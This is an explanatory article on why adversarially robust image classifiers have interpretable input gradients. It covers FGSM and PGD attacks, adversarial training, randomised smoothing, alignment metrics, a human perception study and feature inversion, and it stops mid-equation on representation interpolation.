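# Why adversarially robust vision models are easier to interpret: gradients, feature inversion, visual counterfactuals and embedding similarity

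## Image classifiers, input gradients and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, and after ordinary training, a change too small for a person to notice can switch their answer to a wrong category. Researchers have developed training methods that reduce this weakness, and the resulting networks are called robust models. As an unintended side effect, computing how a robust model's output depends on each pixel tends to give a result that looks meaningful to people, while the same computation on an ordinary network gives something close to television static. Researchers now use this property to picture what a network has learned, explain single decisions and investigate why a model treats two images as similar. An explanation that looks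 right may still misdescribe what the model computes, so much of the research tries to distinguish accurate explanations from those that only look right.

### From pixels to an input gradient

A network takes in a picture as a vector $x$ of numbers. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 entries, one brightness value per pixel. A colour picture has three values per pixel, so one of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries. This size is common for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but most papers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so one brightness step is 1/255.

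From this vector the network computes one score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$. A function with the name softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy $L = -\log p_y$, which is small when the correct class $y$ gets a high probability.

The logits and the loss also depend smoothly (almost everywhere) on the pixels. Hold the weights fixed, nudge one pixel, and the logit of a class moves by some amount; the derivative measures that amount per unit of change. The list of these derivatives for all pixels is the input gradient, $\nabla_x z_c(x)$. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, produces it in a single pass. Near the picture $x$ it gives a linear approximation of the model:

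$$z_c(x+\delta) \approx z_c(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x z_c(x).$$

The input gradient has the same shape as the image, so it can be displayed as one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did this for an ImageNet classifier in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters to the score, and they treated the gradient as the weights of a linear approximation to the network near a given image. For each pixel, they plotted the largest absolute gradient value across the three colour channels, producing what is now known as a saliency map. When they optimised images, they preferred logits to probabilities, because a class's probability can rise even if its own score doesn't, as long as the scores of other classes fall.

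Those early maps carried enough information for Simonyan and colleagues to locate objects by feeding the maps to a standard segmentation algorithm. Their top-5 error in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. But the raw gradients of ordinary networks are so noisy that few people look at them, as Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) remarked in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. The usual remedy is to average gradients over many noisy copies of the picture (SmoothGrad) or along a path of pictures (integrated gradients). Ross and Doshi-Velez worried that smoothing away speckle in the background might hide that the model really is very sensitive to the background.

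### Why tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no relevant difference, yet the model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

Take a score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ over 10,000 pixels, where a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog", and let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon = 4/255 \approx 0.0157$, four brightness steps. The most damaging choice is to push every pixel the full distance, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Each push contributes only 0.000157, but all 10,000 point the same way, so the score moves by

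$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = 0.0157 \times 100 \approx 1.57.$$

If a coin toss decides the direction for each pixel instead, the effects on the score mostly cancel. The expected change is zero, and its standard deviation is $\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 0.016$. The worst perturbation changes every pixel by the same amount but shifts the score by a hundred times this standard deviation. The factor is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with resolution. The worst perturbation lowers a score of +1 to −0.57, which reduces the probability of "cat" from 0.73 to 0.36 if a logistic function converts the score. Random noise of the same size will almost never move that score outside the range from 0.95 to 1.05.

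The input gradient of this model is $w$ for every image. If the plus and minus signs have no spatial order, the gradient looks like salt-and-pepper noise, even though it describes the model exactly. The saliency map is a uniform grey because every weight has the same magnitude.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a real linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, and to a human the pattern they added did not look related to 3s or 7s. For deep networks they used the gradient in place of the weights, adding $\varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ to the picture, a technique called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In their best-known demonstration, they changed the output of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, by altering each pixel by about the smallest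 step an 8-bit image can store.

The 10,000-pixel example shows how small changes can accumulate, but linearity does not fully explain why deep networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks whose output is linear within each of many small regions of pixel space. It found that a picture and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, with markedly more bends in the output along the adversarial direction than along a random one.

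A perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ means little without the norm that measures it. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which can be concentrated in a few pixels or spread over many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an $\ell_2$ length of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. The attack on the linear model has an $\ell_\infty$ size of 4/255 and an $\ell_2$ length of 1.57. A change of 4/255 to all 150,528 entries of an ImageNet picture has an $\ell_2$ length of about 6.1. Budgets in different norms therefore can't be compared directly, and both norms are only rough measures of what people fail to notice.

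### Adversarial training

The obvious defence is to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did so with FGSM and cut one network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%; they also remarked that the trained network's weights looked more localised and interpretable. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the approach the form that most later work uses. They first fix a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations, for instance all those with no pixel change above $\varepsilon$, and then solve

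$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack that looks for the allowed perturbation that makes the loss on a picture as large as possible. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. If the loss were small for every picture under every allowed perturbation, no attack within the budget could succeed.

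Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is strictly an ascent because it increases the loss. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture $x$.
2. Run the network, compute the loss for the correct label, and backpropagate to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
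3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient.
4. Project back into the budget: wherever a pixel now differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$, reset it to the limit. Clip it to the valid range of brightness as well.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the network's weights on the final picture.

One round is $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the step is usually the gradient rescaled to length $\alpha$, and the projection shrinks the total change to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer than that.

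A deep network needs repeated steps because its gradient changes along the way, whereas a single large step would be enough on the linear model, where the gradient is the same everywhere. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 with a budget of 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale). Each training update therefore needs seven extra passes through the network, so the method takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

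PGD is not guaranteed to find the true worst case, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points for each of several test pictures and found that the peaks lay far apart but had very similar heights, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence but not proof, since an attack of another kind might still find a rare higher peak. The number of steps also matters. Networks that they trained on one-step FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD.

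Robustness is a matter of degree. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Adversarial training also generally reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures somewhat.

### Smoothing and gradient penalties

Some experiments on robust models use other methods, which help to show whether an effect belongs to robustness or only to adversarial training. One is randomised smoothing. Take any classifier, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the picture many times over, and return the class that comes up most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the top class comes up with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

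$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. Adversarial training offers no such certificate. The catch is that one can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothed classifier was right on 57% of unaltered pictures and provably right within a radius of 1.0 on 37%.

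Smoothing by averaging over noise does not change a linear classifier. In the cat-and-dog example, the picture with score +1 is 1.0 from the decision boundary, and the attack of length 1.57 moves it across the boundary with or without noise. Any benefit from smoothing a deep network must therefore come from the network's nonlinearity.

"Randomized smoothing" refers to slightly different procedures in different papers. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) define the smoothed network as the average of the softmax outputs over the noise. To follow its gradient, they average the gradients of the logits at 20 noisy copies of the picture. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) use the term for a training objective, the expected loss on noisy pictures.

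The other route penalises the input gradient directly. Ross and Doshi-Velez minimise

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \, \| \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \|_2^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun had proposed the idea in 1992 as "double backpropagation", since training must differentiate a quantity that is already a derivative. Srinivas and colleagues penalise the gradient of the network's output instead of the loss.

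The penalty is closely related to adversarial training. To first order, the worst perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_2$, so training against a one-step attack amounts to adding a gradient norm to the loss. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) sets out this link. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the norm is the sum of absolute gradient entries, the same sum that produced the 1.57. The approximation becomes less accurate the further the network is from linear within the budget.

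### Embeddings and the data manifold

Many vision models return no class at all. They are encoders: they map an image to a vector, its embedding, and users read closeness between vectors as similarity between images. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|_2 \, \|v\|_2},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed; their lengths play no part. CLIP, the subject of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, which training on 400 million image–text pairs has tuned to give matching pairs a high cosine similarity and mismatched pairs a low one. DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, learns from images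 without labels, by training a student network to match the output of a teacher network (a running average of the student's own past weights) on different crops of the same picture. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is a single number that depends on the pixels, so it has an input gradient like any logit, and attacks and robust training carry over to encoders.

Explanations of why robust gradients look meaningful often appeal to the data manifold, the thin, curved set of realistic pictures within the space of all possible images. Almost every possible array of 10,000 brightness values looks like static. From any realistic picture, some directions of change lead along the manifold, such as turning a head slightly or dimming the light, but the great majority lead away from it into noise. No one has an exact description of the manifold, so Srinivas and colleagues estimate it for CIFAR-10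 with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes each picture through a narrow layer and rebuilds it. They allow 128 directions along the manifold at each picture, out of 3,072 in the full space. The number 128 is a setting they chose for the autoencoder, not a measurement of how many directions natural images have.

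## What "perceptually aligned gradients" means and how it is measured

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues wrote mainly about why adversarial training reduces accuracy, but they also noticed that it changes how the input gradient looks. They compared standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet, which merges many of ImageNet's fine-grained classes into a few broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. They trained the robust networks against PGD, some with an $\ell_\infty$ budget and others with an $\ell_2$ one.

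Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of each test picture. The standard networks' gradients had no pattern that a person could make out, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features of the object. For the photographs, the researchers only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest for display, without the averaging that is usually done to make gradients easier to read.

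They then ran PGD on test pictures with budgets far above those used in training. The $\ell_2$ budget rose from 1 to 40 on Restricted ImageNet and from 0.314 to 4.7 on CIFAR-10. An $\ell_2$ change of 40, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, is about 0.10 per value, or 26 brightness steps, which is clearly visible. With a standard network, the attack added noise to the original picture. With a robust network, it produced features of another class, and the result could often pass for a picture of that class, even though the attack has no target class and only raises the loss for the correct label. Blending the original with the attacked picture also gave plausible stages in between.

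Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory, and their evidence was a set of pictures. Two years later, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of robustness research, still cautioned that claims about the human alignment of robust vision models rested mostly on visualisations.

### Three effects under one name

The term "perceptually aligned gradients" comes from Kaur and colleagues, and later authors have not used it consistently. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three effects:

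- **Highlighting.** The gradient at a picture is large where the relevant object is and small elsewhere.
- **Generation.** Following the gradient for many steps, so as to raise the score of a class, adds features of that class to the picture.
- **Sharper averaged maps.** Averaging over noisy copies (SmoothGrad) gives a clearer map than the plain gradient of a standard model.

Kaur and colleagues use "perceptually aligned gradients" to mean generation. Srinivas and colleagues say that Ganz, Kawar and Elad, who later trained networks to have aligned gradients, use it to mean highlighting. Srinivas and colleagues use it for all three meanings. Tsipras and colleagues had shown both highlighting and generation before the term existed.

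The third effect is closely related to the other two. The average of the gradients at noisy copies is the gradient of the averaged model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\nabla_x z_c(x+\eta)\big] = \nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[z_c(x+\eta)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise. A SmoothGrad map of an ordinary network is therefore the plain gradient of a smoothed version of it, and smoothing is one of the ways to make a classifier robust.

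Gradients that highlight the right pixels may still not generate a recognisable object, and gradients that highlight poorly may generate one. A highlighting map describes infinitesimal changes to one picture, whereas an optimiser that follows the gradient adds up dozens of gradients from different pictures, the last of which may be far from the first. If each gradient contains a weak class pattern under noise that varies from step to step, then over 100 steps the pattern grows a hundredfold and the noise only about tenfold, so an object can emerge from gradients that individually look like static. Conversely, a clean map at the starting picture does not guarantee clean gradients at a distance of 40. Saliency maps also usually show absolute values, which discard the sign of the gradient and therefore whether a pixel should become lighter or darker. Such a map can mark the right place without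 showing what the model would add there.

Vision researchers also use "alignment" more broadly, to mean a network's similarity to biological vision. In the 2025 workshop paper *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel measured this similarity for 144 models on 105 benchmarks of brain recordings, human behaviour and recognition performance. The average behavioural score explained about 6% of the variance in robustness under their weakest attack, and practically none under their strongest. They did not examine input gradients, so the weak correlation is not evidence against any of the three effects.

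### How much robustness the effect requires

Tsipras and colleagues obtained all their robust networks through adversarial training, which left open whether that method was responsible for the effect. Kaur and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing. They took a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, trained on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise, and smoothed it with $\sigma = 0.5$. Starting from a given picture, they searched within an $\ell_2$ distance of 40 for the image that maximised the average logit of a chosen target class. Each step therefore followed a SmoothGrad map, recomputed as the picture changed.

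The resulting pictures took on recognisable features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network, while a standard network produced only grain. Kaur and colleagues picked many of the starting pictures and target classes at random, so they are less likely to have selected flattering examples. With $\sigma = 1.0$ the procedure tended to produce a single coherent object, while with $\sigma = 0.25$ it produced fragments of the class across the picture. When they started from random, blurry seeds instead of photographs, the pictures often lacked overall coherence, and one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. Kaur and colleagues took these results as support for the hypothesis that aligned gradients are a general property of robust classifiers. Testing a second training method strengthens the evidence but can't establish that the hypothesis holds for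 all robust classifiers.

In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) studied networks with very little robustness. They adversarially trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with four $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budgets and measured accuracy on unaltered images and under a ten-step PGD attack.

| Training budget | Unaltered pictures | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
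|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard) | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

The gradients of all four adversarially trained networks resembled the object in the picture, even for the network trained with a budget of 1/255, a single brightness step. An attack with a budget of 32/255 turned a cat into something like a dog and a frog into something like a deer. The 1/255 network loses almost no accuracy on unaltered pictures, but it loses nearly all of its accuracy under an attack of 8/255, the budget that most CIFAR-10 work uses.

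*Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) extends the finding to networks that assign a class to every pixel. It describes such weakly trained models as having little to no robustness, and concludes that aligned gradients do not guarantee robustness. The conclusion holds for robustness at the usual budget, but the description understates how robust these models are. At 4/255, the weakest of them still classifies a third of the pictures correctly, compared with one in ten thousand for the standard network. The experiment therefore shows that a little robustness is enough for gradients to look meaningful, not that none is needed.

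An indirect measurement gave a similar result. On a dataset of bird photographs, Aggarwal and colleagues used heat maps from a ResNet-50 to draw a box around the bird, without training the network on box positions. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half the area that the two cover together. The standard network located 60.4% of the birds. With the smallest of three adversarial budgets the figure was 77.9%, but it fell to 74.6% and 69.9% as the budget grew, so more robustness does not always mean better maps. Classification accuracy also fell, from 81.1% for the standard network to 78.7%, 75.9% and 70.0%.

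### Three ways to put a number on alignment

Judging gradients by eye is slow and invites wishful thinking, so several groups have proposed formulas for scoring them. A hard case for comparing these formulas is a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with a dog in a corner of 20 by 20 pixels and grass everywhere else. The classifier has to tell dogs from cats, and the grass carries no information about which animal is present. A good highlighting map therefore marks the 400 pixels in the corner and leaves the other 9,600 blank. In this example, the pixel values vary around zero, equally strongly throughout the picture.

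**Similarity to the image itself.** Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, started from the observation that shapes in the picture reappear in the gradients of robust networks. They define the alignment at a picture $x$ as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\, x \cdot \nabla_x z_c(x) \,|}{\| \nabla_x z_c(x) \|_2},$$

where $c$ is the class that the network predicts. This is the length of the picture times the absolute cosine of its angle with the gradient.

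For a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$, whose sign decides the class, this definition makes alignment equal to robustness. The shortest change that flips the decision runs along $w$ and has length $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|_2$. Since the gradient is $w$, this length is exactly $\alpha(x)$, so a more robust classifier must also be better aligned. The equality no longer holds if the score includes a constant $b$. The earlier cat-and-dog classifier gave a score of +1 to a picture at a distance of 1.0 from the boundary. If $b = 0$, the alignment is also 1.0, but if 0.9 of the score comes from $b$, the alignment is 0.1 at the same distance. The gradient looks like salt-and-pepper noise even when $b = 0$, so alignment can equal robustness without a person recognising anything in the gradient.

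To test the relation on deep networks, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned several copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with gradient penalties of different strengths. For each network, they searched for the nearest adversarial example to each of 1,000 pictures. On ImageNet, a network's median alignment rose clearly with its median robustness; on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. For individual pictures, alignment and robustness correlated closely on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. When the sign was kept, the median of $x \cdot \nabla_x z_c$ divided by the gradient's length was close to zero on ImageNet, because the gradient pointed against the picture about as often as with it. The absolute value in the alignment formula hides this. The spread of the signed values around zero grew with robustness.

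A more basic fault is that the formula can score a useless map above a useful one. In the example of the dog in the corner, a gradient that equals the dog's pixels and is zero elsewhere has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$ with the picture. A faint copy of the whole picture, grass included, is useless but has a cosine of 1, five times higher. The score also depends on how the image file codes brightness. If values run from 0 for black to 1 for white and the dog is perfectly black, a gradient confined to the dog has an alignment of exactly zero. Etmann and colleagues themselves point out that zero-valued regions drop out of the product and that shifts, normalisation and the choice of colour space change the result.

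**Direction of the nearest image of the other class.** Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, objected that a useful map need not highlight the whole input. To tell a 3 from a 5, only the upper half of the digit matters. For a problem with two classes they take the shortest change $\Delta x$ that turns $x$ into a realistic member of the other class, and average its cosine with the gradient of the loss over the dataset:

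$$\overline{\alpha_{\Delta x}} = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \frac{\Delta x \cdot \nabla_x L}{\|\Delta x\|_2 \, \|\nabla_x L\|_2} \right].$$

This measure keeps the sign and works well on the corner example. The nearest cat picture has the same grass, so $\Delta x$ is zero outside the corner. A gradient that matches the change inside the corner has a cosine of 1, while the faint copy of the whole picture has a cosine of at most 0.2. A gradient that is large in the right corner but has the wrong pattern can score zero, so the formula is stricter than the highlighting effect requires.

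$\Delta x$ is difficult to find. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues train one network to generate a change to the picture and a second to judge whether the changed picture belongs to the other class, with a penalty on the size of the change. On two artificial datasets where they knew the true direction, the average cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions was 0.87 and 0.89. This check isn't possible for photographs. If every cat in the collection sat on a sofa, the nearest realistic cat picture would also lack the grass, and $\Delta x$ would cover the whole frame.

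PGD training raised this measure on all four datasets tested. It rose from 0.17 to 0.35 for 3s and 5s from MNIST, and from 0.016 to 0.081 for chest X-rays with and without chronic lung disease. Similarity to the image, rescaled to a cosine, was lower, rising from 0.013 to 0.040 for the digits and from 0.002 to 0.023 for the X-rays. So gradients of robust models point more towards the other class than towards the image itself, but even the highest PGD value for real images corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees. The most aligned model was not always the most robust. On the digits, a network trained directly for a high cosine reached 0.68, but smaller attacks were enough to change its predictions than for the PGD-trained network.

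**Similarity to the score of a diffusion model.** The score is the gradient of the log probability density of images, the direction in which an image becomes more likely. Srinivas and colleagues use it as the standard of comparison. They estimate it with a diffusion model, a generator whose central component is a denoiser $D$, a network that receives a noisy picture and returns its best estimate of the clean one. At noise level $\sigma$ the score is

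$$\nabla_x \log p(x; \sigma) = \frac{D(x, \sigma) - x}{\sigma^2},$$

the correction that the denoiser makes, divided by the noise variance. They set $\sigma$ to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for a version of ImageNet with 64 by 64 pixels. To compare the score with a classifier's gradient they treat both as images and apply LPIPS, a perceptual metric that measures how differently an older network, AlexNet, responds to two images. This measure works for any number of classes, and by it the similarity rises with robustness, peaks at a moderate level and then declines.

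The corner case is awkward for it. Suppose a classifier knew the true distribution of pictures in every class. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of its log probability for "dog" would be

$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

The grass is equally likely with either animal, so if it is also independent of the animal's appearance, it contributes the same amount to both terms on the right and cancels. The ideal gradient is therefore zero on 96% of the picture. Srinivas and colleagues use the class score $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$ as a stand-in for this ideal, but the score is only the first term, so it still includes the changes that would make the grass more realistic. The gradient of a classifier that rightly ignored the grass would differ from the score over most of the picture. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the score only approximates the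 gradient of the best possible classifier. LPIPS may also be unreliable here, because researchers validated it against human judgements of ordinary images, not gradients.

All three formulas compare the gradient with something outside the model: the picture, a member of another class, or the density of natural images. If a network recognised dogs by the grass around them, its gradient could describe its behaviour exactly and highlight only the grass. That gradient would score low on a measure of resemblance to a good map.

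### A test on people

None of these formulas involves a human observer, although "perceptual" implies one. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) measured whether changes computed from a robust network alter what people report seeing. They used four versions of a ResNet-50, one standard and three adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They computed changes to Restricted ImageNet pictures either to make the network leave the correct category or to make it choose a specified one. They limited each change to an $\ell_2$ length of 30 because random changes up to about that size leave human answers stable.

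Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. They almost always chose the original category when the changes came from the standard network. When the changes had length 30 and came from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers differed from the original category. When the change was meant to produce a particular category, workers chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

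One control moved the picture straight towards a random photograph of the target category, within the same limit. This did not raise the share of target answers, so the effect depends on which pixels the robust network's gradient selects. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. The targeted changes also worked on pictures from outside the original dataset, with success rates of 51% for pictures of the same animals from other sources and 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media.

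The effect on people also depended on the training budget. Changes from the network with a budget of 1 affected people less than those from the network with a budget of 3, and changes from the network with a budget of 10 had to be larger to have the same effect. People were also more stable than a second robust network trained in the same way from a different random start. The changes had to be about twice as large for people to leave the original category as often as that network did.

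This is much stronger evidence than a figure of selected examples, but it covers only generation, because nobody in the experiment judged a gradient map. The forced-choice test is also easy to pass, since a person who has to pick one of nine animals may answer "dog" because of a snout-like patch, without seeing a convincing dog. In the study by Gaziv and colleagues, people chose the target category most often, 70% of the time, when the images were generated from pure noise, even though the images for some categories often looked unconvincing.

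## Feature visualisation and inversion in robust classifiers

Gaziv and colleagues started some of their images from pure noise, so every recognisable shape in them came from the gradients of a robust network. Researchers have long optimised images from noise to study what a network computes, but with standard networks they had to add assumptions about what pictures look like to get recognisable results. Two papers from 2019 showed that robust networks produce such results without these assumptions.

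### Two optimisation problems

Feature visualisation and feature inversion both hold the network's weights fixed and change the picture by gradient steps. Let $R(x)$ be the representation of a picture $x$, meaning the activations of the layer just before the class scores. In a ResNet-50 this is a vector of 2,048 numbers, and the class scores are a linear function of it. Feature visualisation looks for a picture that makes one entry of the vector, or one class score, as large as possible:

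$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, R(x)_i.$$

Feature inversion looks for a picture whose whole vector matches that of a given picture $x_0$:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \, \| R(x) - R(x_0) \|_2.$$

Inversion shows how much of one image a representation retains, so anyone can compare the result with the original. Feature visualisation has no correct answer to check against, because it searches all possible images for one that strongly activates a single unit.

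An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so many different pictures must share nearly the same 2,048-number representation. Vision scientists call stimuli that differ physically but look the same to an observer "metamers". By analogy, two images are model metamers if a network gives them nearly the same representation. Inversion from a random start can find such images. The network discards roughly the same information as human vision if all metamers of a dog photograph look like that dog to people, but not if some of them look like static.

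### Why standard networks needed a prior

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, inverted every layer of a standard ImageNet network, starting from noise. They did not minimise the distance between representations alone. They added a prior, a penalty on pictures that lack some general property of photographs:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \, \| R(x) - R(x_0) \|_2^2 + \lambda \, \mathcal{P}(x).$$

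Their prior $\mathcal{P}$ had two parts. One kept pixel values within the normal range. The other, called total variation, penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. If $h_p$ is the difference between pixel $p$ and its right-hand neighbour, and $v_p$ the difference between $p$ and the pixel below it, the penalty is

$$\sum_p \big( h_p^2 + v_p^2 \big)^{\beta/2}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ the reconstructions contained isolated spikes. With $\beta = 2$ the spikes disappeared, but edges became washed out.

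For the final layer, which holds the 1,000 class scores, the strongest prior gave an average error of 8.5% of the typical distance between the scores of two different photographs. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the smoothness penalty a hundred times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%, but the pictures barely resembled anything natural. The optimiser had still succeeded in finding metamers, images with nearly the same class scores as the original photographs.

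The follow-up *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) treated inversion and visualisation in one framework. Thirteen participants saw pairs of inversions made with no prior, a weak prior or a strong prior, and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. They preferred at least a weak prior at every layer tested, and a strong one for the deepest.

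A prior can make reconstructed images easier to understand, but it also makes it harder to tell which features come from the network. Smooth surfaces in a reconstruction, for example, may reflect the representation or just the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Some inversions of deep layers contained large green areas, and Mahendran and Vedaldi argued that the green must come from the network because their prior treats all colour channels equally. They could argue this only because their prior is a short formula whose effects are easy to work out.

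Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to turn representations back into pictures, so the prior was itself learned. The network recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities. But a network trained on photographs can fill in typical details that the representation doesn't contain. If a representation contained only "cow", the decoder could still add grass under the animal, because cows in photographs usually stand on grass.

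### Inversion without a prior

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, made this objection to earlier inversion methods and left the prior out. They trained ResNet-50 networks against PGD attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, which reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 98.0% to 92.4% on Restricted ImageNet and from 76.1% to 57.9% on the full ImageNet.

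To invert a representation, they took 10,000 gradient steps to minimise only the distance between the two vectors. Their only limit on the total change to the image was an $\ell_2$ norm of 1,000, which had no effect because two images of this size with values from 0 to 1 can be at most 388 apart.

Inverting a robust network's representation produced an image that resembled the target photograph in its main features, though not in every detail, whether the starting image was Gaussian noise or an unrelated photograph. With a standard network, starting from noise produced nothing meaningful. Starting from a photograph produced an image that still looked like that photograph but had nearly the same representation as the target, so the image and the target were metamers for the network, although no person would confuse them.

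This effect extends well beyond the distances that the training covered, so it does not follow trivially from discouraging large responses to changes shorter than 3. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the inversion with a limit on how far the picture could move from its starting point, and raised the limit in stages. The standard network's representation came close to the target's after a small change. The robust network's came close only when the limit was far above the training budget. Even under tight limits, where the match was poor, the changed picture showed some features of the target.

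Inversion also worked for structured random patterns and for photographs from ImageNet classes absent from the robust network's training data. The representation must therefore keep more information than is needed to tell nine kinds of animal apart.

If every representation has a recognisable picture, one can also look at the pictures between two representations. For two photographs $x_1$ and $x_2$, Engstrom and colleagues solved

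$$x_\lambda = \arg\min_x \big\| \lambda R(x_1) + (1-\lambda) R(x_2) - R(x) \big\|_2$$

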